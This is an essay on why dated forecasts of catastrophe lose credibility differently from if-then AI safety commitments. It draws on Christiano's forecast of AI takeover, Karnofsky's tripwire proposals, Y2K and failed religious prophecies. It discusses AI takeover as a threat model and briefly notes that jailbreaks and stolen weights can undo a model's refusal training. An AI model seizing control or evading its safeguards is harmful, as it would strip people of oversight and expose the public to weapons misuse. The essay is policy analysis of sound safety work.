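# Dated Doom Forecasts and If-Then Safety Commitments: Which Kind of Warning Stays Credible

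## Dated forecasts and if-then commitments

People who warn of a catastrophe tend to tie the warning to either a date or a condition. A preacher might announce the year in which the world will end, while an artificial intelligence (AI) company might promise to hold back any model that can do a particular dangerous thing. Central banks also use conditions when they say at what level of unemployment they will reconsider interest rates. Often the harm doesn't come, or doesn't come when expected, and the audience has to decide how seriously to take the next warning. Researchers and companies now issue both kinds of warning about AI, so it matters for AI policy which kind people continue to take seriously.

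A dated forecast is a statement that an event will happen, or has a stated probability of happening, by a named time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave one in Toronto in November 2026. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano began a series of three public lectures with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals would make the decisions on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The forecast has a deadline, November 2029, and describes the event clearly enough that most people could agree on whether it had happened. However, "high risk" is not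 a number, so if there is no takeover by the deadline, people could still disagree about how wrong Christiano was.

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a named action if a named condition is met. OpenAI made one in December 2023 in the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, quoted in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024). The company rated its models' dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, one of them chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model rated high in any area, OpenAI promised not to release it until protections had brought the rating down to medium. The condition is called the trigger, and the promised protection or restraint is called the safeguard. A trigger that describes what a model can do is a capability threshold, and a company's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards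 is a safety framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if-then commitments are a key part of the frameworks of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models.

Credibility here means how far an audience believes a source's next warning and acts on it. Non-occurrence means the harm has not happened by the time the audience judges the warning. After non-occurrence, a source can get more or less credibility than it deserves. The LessWrong essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* gives one reason. People usually warn about fairly bad events, and a bad enough event is worth a warning even when it is improbable, so most such warnings will be false alarms even if everyone who gives them judges the odds perfectly. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient not to take 100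 mg of an untested drug. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor's advice was sound given what anyone knew at the time, but the patient now has less reason to listen when the doctor objects to a larger dose, or at least feels that way.

### Two differences in one comparison

Christiano said what he thinks will happen by a certain date, while OpenAI promised what it would do if a condition were met. Predictions and promises can each be tied to either a date or a condition, which gives four combinations.

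| | Tied to a date | Tied to a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Dated forecast: there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026) | Conditional forecast: if developers build AI as fast as they can, the chance of a takeover is about even (Christiano, 2026) |
| Promise | Dated commitment: sixteen companies will have safety frameworks by the 2025 AI summit in France | If-then commitment: if a model rates "high" for danger, OpenAI will not release it until protections lower the rating (2023) |

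The dated commitment comes from Karnofsky's description of the sixteen companies' announcement. The conditional forecast comes from the same Toronto lectures as the dated one, and press coverage shows how easily the two are confused. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, quotes Christiano as saying that if people built AI "as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can", the result would be "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". In the article's opening line, Wilkins drops the condition and adds a date, writing that a coin toss may be the best odds available for averting a takeover "over the next year or so".

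Christiano's other figures from that month need the same care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports a dated forecast with no condition. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, gives a figure for a different event, a one in three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government arrives within a year if nobody slows development. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports a takeover risk of close to 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. If the companies do take those steps and no takeover has happened by late 2029, the 50% figure would be untested, but anyone who remembered only "three years" would count it as a miss.

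The same statement can be read as a forecast or a promise. In January 2012 the committee that sets US interest rates announced that it expected to keep them exceptionally low until at least "late 2014". Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, point out that economists could read this in two ways. It might be a forecast that the economy would stay weak and that the committee would respond as it usually did, which they call Delphic. Or it might be a pledge to hold rates down for longer than the economy required, which they call Odyssean, after Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. If the economy had recovered early and rates had risen in 2013, anyone who had read the statement as a pledge would have seen a broken promise, while those who had read it as a forecast would have seen one made obsolete by new conditions.

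This limits what a comparison of AI forecasts with safety frameworks can prove. If the public lost faith in dated forecasts and kept faith in if-then commitments, the cause could be the date, or people could simply forgive promises more readily than predictions. Control also differs, since forecasters mostly have none over the event, whereas the companies making commitments build the systems in question. It would be cleaner to change one thing at a time by comparing dated forecasts with conditional forecasts, or dated commitments with if-then commitments.

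### False predictions and broken promises

A prediction fails if it turns out to be false, whereas a promise fails if the person who made it doesn't keep it. The philosopher Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, illustrates this difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife gave him while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If both lists say "bacon" but the man has picked up pork chops, the detective can correct his list by changing the word. The shopper can't fix his mistake that way, because his job was to buy what was on the list. Assertions, including predictions, work like the detective's list, and promises work like the shopper's.

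Revising a forecast is therefore different from revising a commitment. A forecaster who named 2027 and then sees slower progress than expected should name a later year. But a company that cannot supply a safeguard when its model reaches the trigger does not keep its promise by rewriting the framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* notes that people can take back promises as well as claims, but in its example the person who received the promise allows the withdrawal. A safety framework is a promise to the public, and nobody in particular can release the company from it. Companies also tend to reserve a right to revise, so people can disagree about whether a given revision breaks the promise or exercises that right. Critics and defenders of Anthropic disagreed about this in February 2026, when the company rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

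Searle adds that a prediction expresses a belief and a promise expresses an intention, whether or not the speaker has either. Audiences look for signs that the speaker does. Wilkins attacked Christiano's forecast before the year ended, arguing that a man who believed it would not sit on OpenAI's board. That objection is irrelevant to whether the forecast is true, but it can damage a forecaster's credibility long before any date passes.

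Promises have their own weakness, which Campbell and colleagues describe for central banks. A bank can benefit from a promise before keeping it, because the promise changes what people expect. Once it has that benefit, the bank would only lose by following through, so it would rather not, and a public that foresees this won't believe the promise. Only the bank's reputation for accuracy and honesty holds it to its word. An AI company with a voluntary framework is in much the same position, because its safeguard falls due just when it has a newly capable and valuable model.

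The condition in an if-then statement may never come about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals*, Dorothy Edgington imagines saying "If you press that button there will be an explosion" to someone who then leaves the button alone. On one theory of conditionals, the remark was not true because there was no explosion, but this is not a fault in it. A related theory treats the statement like a bet that returns the stake if the condition fails. *A Theory of Conditional Assertion* (2019) opens with a stronger slogan, that when the condition turns out false, the affirmation "is as if it had never been made". Philosophers dispute the details, and on some accounts the remark can still be right or wrong, depending on what would have happened had someone pressed the button. An audience can also ask what would have happened, but it will seldom be able to find out.

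Years without a catastrophe therefore affect the four combinations differently. They count against a dated forecast, by an amount that depends on the probability it gave. They leave a conditional forecast untested if its condition has not been met. A dated commitment is kept if the promised act took place on time, whether or not a catastrophe occurred. An if-then commitment whose trigger no model has reached is neither kept nor broken, which protects the company's credibility but gives it no record of keeping its word when that was expensive. If a model does reach the trigger and the company applies the safeguard, the absence of a catastrophe could mean that the safeguard worked or that it was unnecessary, and the audience cannot tell which without other evidence.

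The audience can at least check whether companies do what they committed to do. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, on matters such as pre-release testing and model security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) could examine whether the companies had kept them even though no disaster had tested those commitments.

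### Karnofsky's if-then commitments, step by step

The phrase was already in use when Holden Karnofsky wrote his paper. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, had asked companies for "if-then" commitments to bridge the time until regulation was ready. Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and reviews companies' risk reports. His paper discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

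His general formula is that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even developing the model if the protections need more time. The paper works through one case in detail, an AI model that acts as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of them want to. A model that could replace a human expert would give expert help to anyone with access to it.

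The first step is to define the trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In his example, a model reaches the tripwire when its interactive advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The notes describe this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise, and say a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent. Karnofsky does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

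Two safeguards follow, each addressing a way to get around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Users can "jailbreak" a model by finding patterns of dialogue that make it drop its restrictions, so the developer may release it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can undo the refusal training, so the developer must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

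Testing has to start before any model reaches the trigger. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run that. Researchers can instead set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or have a human expert play the part of the model to learn where advice helps most. The most common tests in 2024 were the cheapest, questions about chemistry and biology. These are much easier than the trigger itself, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from it, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model is close. Results can also understate a model's ability if it would do better with different prompting or extra tools, or overstate it if the model has memorised similar problems.

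Because of this uncertainty, Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the safeguard is required once tests suggest the trigger is near, before the capability is clearly present. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective computing power and aimed for a sixfold margin. A buffer makes the commitment safer but harder to check, because the company itself judges what counts as "near".

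The triggers were also loosely worded. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a follow-up published that December, Karnofsky (2024) observed that the companies' versions left a lot of room for interpretation. Google's referred to "significantly enabling a non-expert", which does not specify what to test. Karnofsky proposed pairing each trigger with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run, such as having the model guide an amateur through all of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Once a model passes, no practical test remains that could rule out the danger, so the developer should arguably act as though the model may well have reached the trigger.

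Karnofsky's main reason for favoring if-then commitments is that they let companies and governments prepare for risks that are not yet present without slowing development now. In 2024 he thought that even the best models probably fell short of his trigger. People who expected the capability soon could still sign the same commitment as people who expected it late or never. The first group would expect to need important safeguards before long, while the second would expect to do little beyond testing. They would not have to agree on dates first, and a decade without the capability would not discredit anyone who had signed.

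Planning for an if-then commitment still requires estimating dates. Strong security takes years to build, so a company has to estimate when its models will reach the trigger. Karnofsky imagines a roadmap that starts by expecting dangerous capabilities "in N years". If the models reach the trigger sooner than estimated, the company has to choose between a delay and breaking its promise.

Karnofsky acknowledged other limits. He thought that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run, and that regulation would have to follow. He also allowed for an escape clause, under which a company could stop complying if a less careful rival were close to building a more capable model. This is sensible for a company worried about losing to reckless competitors, but it makes the promise weakest under heavy competition, when outsiders would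 most want to rely on it. By February 2026 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic and had changed his mind about part of the design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he called it a mistake to have imagined a single "risk line" that models would cross at a useful moment. A company may lose the ability to show that its model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous, and he expected that a company pausing alone in that interval would mostly look as if it were crying wolf. If he is right, a company that acts on an if-then commitment can face the same accusation that people who make dated forecasts often do.

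### A question that evidence can answer

A source's credibility can be tested by whether the audience still acts on its next warning after a period without catastrophe. Action is better evidence than opinion, because people can tell a pollster that they trust a forecaster and still stay at home when the forecaster tells them to leave. Depending on the case, the relevant action could be a household taking shelter, an investor moving money or a legislature passing a bill. Both warnings have to come from the same source, because a failed prophecy may also damage the credibility of other people who sound similar, which is a separate effect. For a dated forecast, the next warning is often a new date. For an if-then commitment, it is usually the company's own announcement that a model has reached the trigger, and the company has to act on it first.

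## How much a passed date should cost the forecaster

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in light of evidence, shows how much trust a forecaster should lose when a named date passes and nothing has happened. The audience starts with some level of trust, then estimates how likely that outcome was if the forecaster is reliable and how likely it was if the forecaster is not. The more the two estimates differ, the more the audience's trust should change.

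Suppose the audience initially thinks a source has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable source's probabilities match how often events happen, so events it rates at 90% happen nine times in ten. Events an unreliable source warns about happen only 5% of the time, whatever probability it gives them. These figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

Suppose we start with 50% trust in a source that gives a 90% chance of a catastrophe by a certain date, and the date passes without one. A reliable source would miss this way 10% of the time and an unreliable one 95% of the time, so our trust should fall to 10/(10 + 95), or about 10%. If the source had said 20%, a reliable source would miss 80% of the time, and our trust should fall only to 80/(80 + 95), or about 46%. Three missed 20% forecasts in a row would lower it to about 37%, and about thirteen would lower it as much as a single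 missed 90% forecast.

The vagueness of Christiano's "high risk" therefore matters a lot. Someone who took it to mean 90% should lose nearly all trust in him if 2029 ends without a takeover, while someone who took it to mean 20% should hardly change their mind.

Multiplying the misses together works only if each forecast is a separate test. If a forecaster announces every January that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe "within three years", the forecasts overlap, and one year without a catastrophe counts towards several of them. An audience that counted each as a separate miss would penalize the forecaster too much.

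If the catastrophe does follow a 20% forecast, trust in the source should rise from 50% to 80%, because the event was four times as likely if the source was reliable as if it was not. People who give low probabilities to unlikely disasters lose little trust when the disaster doesn't happen and gain a lot when it does, provided that people survive it.

### The same sum for a promise

For an if-then commitment, the audience wants to know whether the company will keep its word. Suppose again that the audience starts out 50% confident that the company is reliable, that reliable companies keep such promises 90% of the time when the trigger is met, and that other companies keep them 30% of the time.

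| What the audience sees | Chance if the source is reliable | Chance if it is not | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 90% forecast misses | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| A 20% forecast misses | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Three 20% forecasts miss | 51% | 86% | 37% |
| No model meets the trigger | Same for both | Same for both | 50% |
| A model meets the trigger and the company breaks its promise | 10% | 70% | 12.5% |
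| A model meets the trigger and the company keeps its promise | 90% | 30% | 75% |

A company that breaks a promise loses almost as much credibility as a forecaster who misses a 90% forecast. It loses none if the trigger for its promise is never met, however many years pass. After ten years, a company whose if-then commitment was never triggered could look more trustworthy than a forecaster who had missed three dates, although the audience would know no more about the company than it did at the start. A warning can stay credible because it is sound or because nothing has tested it, and it is hard to tell which without looking closely.

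Even the 50% in the fourth row is generous. It holds only if reliable and unreliable companies are equally likely to report that no model has met the trigger. But companies write their own triggers and run many of the tests, so a company that doesn't intend to keep its promise has a reason to word the trigger vaguely or test for it halfheartedly. If half of reliable companies would declare a trigger met over some period, but only a fifth of unreliable ones would, then a period with no declaration should lower trust from 50% to about 38%.

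### When a false alarm is the right decision

Many warnings, such as sirens and evacuation orders, come without a probability. Whoever issues one has to decide how likely a disaster must be before acting, and weather forecasters have a simple rule for this. Suppose protective action costs C, the disaster would cost L to people who had not protected themselves, and the chance of disaster is p. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × L, so a warning is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L. If the loss would be 50 times the cost of acting, a 2% chance is enough.

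Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied this cost-loss rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. They priced the villagers' response at $60 (six people each losing an hour's work at $10) and the damage from a wolf at $600 (three sheep at $200 each). On those figures, the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Even if he judged the odds perfectly, up to nine in ten of his shouts could then be false, but the villagers in the fable gave up on him after two or three false alarms.

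The share of warnings that are false alarms depends on how often the forecaster has strong evidence. If every probability from 0 to 100% came up equally often, 49% of warnings issued at a 2% threshold would be false alarms by Roulston and Smith's formula, because many warnings would come when disaster was very likely. But forecasters seldom see evidence that makes a catastrophe probable, so most of their warnings will come at probabilities only a little above the threshold and will turn out to be false alarms.

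An audience that understands that each warning is unlikely to come true should be patient with false alarms. If it starts out 50% confident that a source's warnings come true 2% of the time rather than never, one false alarm should lower that confidence to 49.5%, and it would take 35 in a row to lower it to a third. An audience that hears each warning as a confident prediction will stop trusting the source much sooner.

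Roulston and Smith modelled whether forecasters should wait until they are surer if people ignore sources that often raise false alarms. In the simplest version of their model, the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold, so 60% of people act on warnings from a forecaster who waits for a 60% chance. When the cost of acting is small compared with the possible loss, the best threshold is about 58%. The UK's Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the plain cost-loss rule but makes sense if the public is impatient with false alarms.

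There are two reasons not to apply this result to catastrophes. First, Roulston and Smith assumed how false alarms affect compliance and said the real effect was poorly understood; researchers have since measured it for storm warnings. Second, in their model, raising the threshold helps little when the event is rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Such people respond only when forecasters are nearly certain, which is rare, and waiting for that reduced expected costs by less than 5%. Roulston and Smith preferred that forecasters publish the probability and let people apply their own costs and losses. This also protects the forecaster, since an audience told "2%" has less reason to feel misled.

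### Warnings that prevent the harm

The sums so far assume that a warning has no effect on the event. But warnings are often meant to get people to prevent the event, and if they succeed, the forecaster looks wrong. Suppose a source gives a 90% chance of disaster if nobody acts, people do act, and their efforts work nine times in ten. The chance of disaster falls to 9%. If nothing happens, trust in the source should fall from 50% to about 48%, whereas without the preventive work it would have fallen to 10%. How far trust should fall therefore depends heavily on whether the preventive work did anything, which people still argue about for the year-2000 computer bug.

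Many older programs stored years as two digits, so a computer could read "00" as 1900. During the 1990s, experts warned that many kinds of systems might fail together on 1 January 2000, cutting off power and water and wiping out bank records. Companies and governments spent perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion on checks and repairs, and only scattered, mostly minor faults occurred that day. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's response, said soon afterwards that experts had told him two years earlier that the world as we knew it would end if nobody did more than they had already done. This forecast was conditional, and its condition was not met because people did much more.

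Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. Quiggin, an economist who had been skeptical beforehand, looked at places where people had made few repairs. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and Italians worked only on critical systems. In November 1999 a British task force told travelers to stay away from Italy and Germany around the new year. Neither country suffered serious failures, and the many small businesses and schools that had done little to prepare didn't either.

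Quiggin also thought the evidence was available in advance. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as systems began handling dates in the following year. That implied about twice as many in 2000, yet 1999 passed without a reported failure of a critical system. He thought most organizations could have fixed things as they broke and thoroughly checked only the few systems that had to run continuously.

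*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) defends the repairs. Martyn Thomas had led Deloitte's international work on the bug, so he had inside knowledge but also a reputation at stake. He lists faults that engineers found by setting clocks forward. At a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers failed to recognize the new date and shut down the reactor. At a Chrysler factory, the security system locked everyone in or out. Engineers missed some faults. Software in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

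Thomas's lecture also includes figures that weaken the comparison with Italy. In 1999 Americans spent about $195 on the problem per telephone line, a rough stand-in for the amount of computer equipment, and Italians spent about $97. By this measure, Italy did about half as much as the United States. Countries that started late could also use work that others had paid for. Repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and eventually a few pennies, because programmers had built tools to automate them. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* makes the same point about South Korea and Russia, where software makers' patches protected people who had not prepared.

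Quiggin answered that if the danger really lay in vast numbers of individual devices that someone had to check one by one, as the warnings said, Italians could not have escaped it by borrowing American software. If they could escape it that way, other countries might have waited too. His argument seems right about the more extreme warnings, and Thomas accepted that suppliers, consultants and others had exaggerated the threat and that computer systems depended on each other less than people had feared. But the argument does not show that the reactor or the hospital software would have been fine without attention. Forecasters who said that many systems contained serious faults should have kept most of their credibility, while those who forecast a general collapse should have lost a good deal of theirs, since there was little sign of one even where people had done much less to prevent it.

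Nobody properly established at the time whether the Y2K repairs had prevented serious failures. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government published a 17-page final report that did not compare costs and benefits. Quiggin thought the incentives had favored full repair from the start, because an official who argued for waiting would be blamed for any failure, while one who argued for repairing everything could credit the repairs if little went wrong. After any missed date, a forecaster can likewise claim that the warning prevented the disaster. To check that claim, the audience needs a group that did not act on the warning, or tests like the Swedish one.

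### Forecasts that nobody could see come true

Forecasts of human extinction are also hard to judge fairly, because nobody would be left to credit a forecaster who was right. Anyone alive to look back will find that every past forecast of extinction failed, even if the forecasters judged the odds perfectly. Some philosophers and scientists go further and conclude that we can learn little about the danger from having survived.

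*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate risks from the historical record will therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy all observers. If the same reasoning applied to forecasters, they could keep naming new extinction dates as the old ones passed and never lose credibility.

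Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the argument. He begins with a comparison that seems to support it, in which a woman catches only large fish with a net whose holes are six inches wide. Her catch is no evidence of how many small fish are in the pond, because the net could not have held them. In the same way, it seems, people could not have found an extinction in their own past. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide holes are themselves evidence that there are no small fish. Her conclusion should depend on everything she knows, including how she came to have that net, and not just on whether she could have caught something else.

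Thomas then imagines a planet where a supervolcano may erupt in each generation and may kill everyone when it does. Someone living after many generations knows that no eruption has killed everyone. He could not have observed otherwise, but he is much more likely to exist that late if fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas compares him to someone who sees a coin land tails a thousand times and concludes that heads is very unlikely. Thomas adds a Martian who watches the same history from safety, to show that the danger to the observer makes no difference. She should draw the same conclusion.

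Thomas's argument looks even stronger for a dated forecast than for the geological record, because the audience already exists when it hears the forecast and can wait to see whether it survives until the date. In another of his examples, a researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little from finding that they have all reached 100. If the researcher had picked the same people at random when they were young, their survival would be good evidence for the diet. People who live past a forecast extinction are like the second group, so they should lower their trust in the forecaster by the usual amount, to about 10% after a 90% forecast and 46% after a 20% one.

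Many forecasters give small probabilities, though, and for those a passed date should usually reduce trust very little. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, discuss a 2022 tournament in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and experienced forecasters gave 0.38%. These estimates differ about eightfold, but someone who trusted both groups equally at the start and was still alive in 2100 should then give 49.3% weight to the AI experts' figure and 50.7% to the forecasters'.

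The audience also cannot easily judge forecasters by their records on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Yet under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

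*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities by arguing that people can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Such a record partly helps, because a forecaster who expects extinction usually expects certain advances in AI to come first. But someone could be right about every advance and still be badly wrong about whether the last step kills anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about a successful election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year.

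### Does a run of false alarms show that the danger is safe?

Losing trust in a forecaster is different from deciding that the danger isn't real. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, addressed the second in his example of the doctor and the untested drug, in which the patient ignores the warnings and dies at 1,000 mg. He argued that people were making the patient's mistake about AI when they said that earlier worries had come to nothing and that new ones could be ignored. A warning that something "might happen now" has not failed just because it didn't happen this time, and some dangers grow at each step.

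The obvious reply is that each safe dose gives the patient a little more reason to think the drug is harmless. A problem in Falk, Lipson and Konold's (1994) *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* shows how both sides can be right. You are looking for a letter, and there is an 80% chance that it is in your desk. If it is there, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. You open them one at a time.

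| Drawers opened, all empty | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer makes it less likely that the letter is in the desk at all, but more likely that it is in the next drawer. If the drawers are doses and the letter marks the harmful one, the patient is right that the drug is more likely to be harmless than it first seemed, and the doctor is right that the next dose is riskier than the first one was.

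However, the risk rises like this only because there are eight drawers and the letter is equally likely to be in each. Another of Alexander's examples has no fixed endpoint. He compares a theory that each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike with a theory that the chance is zero. Someone who starts out evenly split should put 48.5% on the first theory after three new types of weapon and no strike. As Alexander says, that is a small change. But it also lowers the estimated risk from the next weapon slightly, from 1% to 0.97%, so any evidence that the danger is growing has to come from something other than the lack of a strike.

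The best objection to Alexander's argument is that it assumes its conclusion. We know the doctor is right to worry about larger doses because every substance is toxic in a large enough amount, but people disagree about whether AI has a catastrophic dose. A skeptic can therefore accept all of the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion. Alexander limits his claim to dangers that become more likely over time, which excludes someone who says before every election that the winners will abolish elections. He counts AI among the growing dangers because it would be surprising if AI systems in the year 2500 still could not break into important computer systems or help terrorists. That is a good reason to expect more dangerous capabilities, but a weaker reason to expect a catastrophe, because people may get better at defending themselves as they gain experience with each new system.

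Alexander's argument defeats the claim that the next AI system must be safe because the earlier ones were, but it doesn't show how dangerous the next one is. It also explains why someone can become more worried while nothing goes wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that this can be reasonable for AI. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that developers will build human-level AI by some date, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do. Your overall risk is 5%. On the day they build it, your estimate should double to 10%, even though no disaster has happened. You might learn only later that you were safe.

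A forecaster should eventually stop warning if nothing happens, and arithmetic can show when. Take someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. After 500 quiet days, they should still be 98% sure. After 990, they should be only about 50% sure. Most of the loss of confidence comes at the very end, so mocking the forecaster halfway through is premature, but a forecaster who is still 98% sure in the last week is ignoring the evidence. This calculation is possible only if the forecaster has said how the risk is spread over the period.

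## Religious predictions of the end of the world

Religious groups that announce the day the world will end make the plainest dated forecasts, and they often claim to be certain. Harold Camping, an American Christian broadcaster, said that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011 and destroy the rest of creation on 21 October. He called the biblical evidence "too overwhelming and specific to be wrong". A reliable source is never wrong when it claims certainty, so by Bayes' rule nobody should have trusted Camping's method on 22 May, after his first prediction had failed. Believers often avoid that conclusion, and researchers have argued since the 1950s about how they do it and how often they succeed.

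### Did Camping's followers believe him?

Camping ran Family Radio, a network with 164 stations and relays in the United States. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC and put the end of the world 7,000 years later. He got the 7,000 years by combining a verse in which God gives seven days' warning of the flood with another that likens a day to a thousand years. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars promoting the date, partly on 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

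People may profess such a belief only to fit in at their church. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) tested for this by offering money that would be worthless if Camping was right. They recruited 23 of his followers outside his Bible study in Alameda, California, on two Sundays shortly before the date, and 29 Seventh-day Adventists in San Francisco for comparison. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but they hold that nobody can know the date.

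Each participant saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. A researcher then tossed one coin for some participants and four for others, and drew a ball only if every coin came up heads. Participants who had circled the amount drawn got a check for it, dated four weeks ahead, and the rest got a $5 check they could use at once. Because the draw set the amount, nobody could gain by misstating their preferences.

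Half of the Adventists would give up $5 now for $7 or less in four weeks. Of the 23 Camping followers, 22 turned down every amount below $500, and the other held out for $200. If the followers were otherwise as patient as the Adventists, the typical one must have been at least 98.6% sure that the world as they knew it would end on the predicted date. Someone who privately expected life to go on could have received an average of $79 by waiting, instead of $5, whenever the choice counted. Pretending to believe was therefore fairly expensive, costing about $37 on average when a single coin toss decided whether the choice counted. The followers were just as unwilling to wait with one coin toss as with four.

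The sample was small, and people who attended Camping's Bible study that month were probably among his most committed listeners. About half of those approached declined after reading the consent form, but some refused because the task seemed like gambling or Sunday work, which suggests that the strictest believers stayed out. The Adventists' answers make it unlikely that the followers had misunderstood the task or distrusted the checks. The experiment is good evidence that these followers were sincere, though it can't show whether Camping was.

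After 21 May the researchers could no longer reach the followers directly, so they read 1,538 posts from an online forum for believers. Two hours after the predicted start, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that Camping had misread the time and that the event would come at midnight in Jerusalem. Eight other posts endorsed this within hours. When midnight passed, someone noticed that the moderator had ignored daylight saving time, which gave believers another hour. The revisions continued until about 23 May, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. The October date also passed.

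Followers who kept believing for a day after the prediction failed were less absurd than they look. Suppose a follower was 99% confident in Camping and believed Camping was 99% sure of the date. If an unreliable source would miss 95% of the time, the follower's confidence should have fallen only to about 51%. But a second miss at the same level of certainty should have lowered it to about 1%, and followers on the forum went through several misses in two days.

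### The Seekers and *When Prophecy Fails*

The most famous claim about believers whose predicted date passes uneventfully is that the failure makes them more zealous. It comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a small group, often called the Seekers, led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago. Martin believed that aliens sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists learned of her from a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

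Festinger and his co-authors expected that people who had given up a lot for a belief, and who had fellow believers around them, would keep it after its prediction failed and recruit harder to reassure themselves. Festinger soon built this into his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief clashes with what they know. *When Prophecy Fails* describes events that match this expectation. The group makes one brief attempt at publicity in late summer and then mostly avoids outsiders and reporters. No saucer comes on the night of 20 December, and early the next morning Martin receives a message that her group has spread so much light that God has called off the flood. The members then contact the press themselves, and the book presents the most committed as unshaken weeks later.

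Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, compared the book with the researchers' notes, which had been sealed among Festinger's papers. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) found that the group had been recruiting for months. From April 1954, Martin's messages told her to spread the news. She told the observers that her job until the cataclysm was to gather recruits, and she clashed with police over her approaches to high school students. Charles Laughead, a physician and her most active follower, sent announcements to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none of them printed the first one, but a magazine published it in September and a sequel in October.

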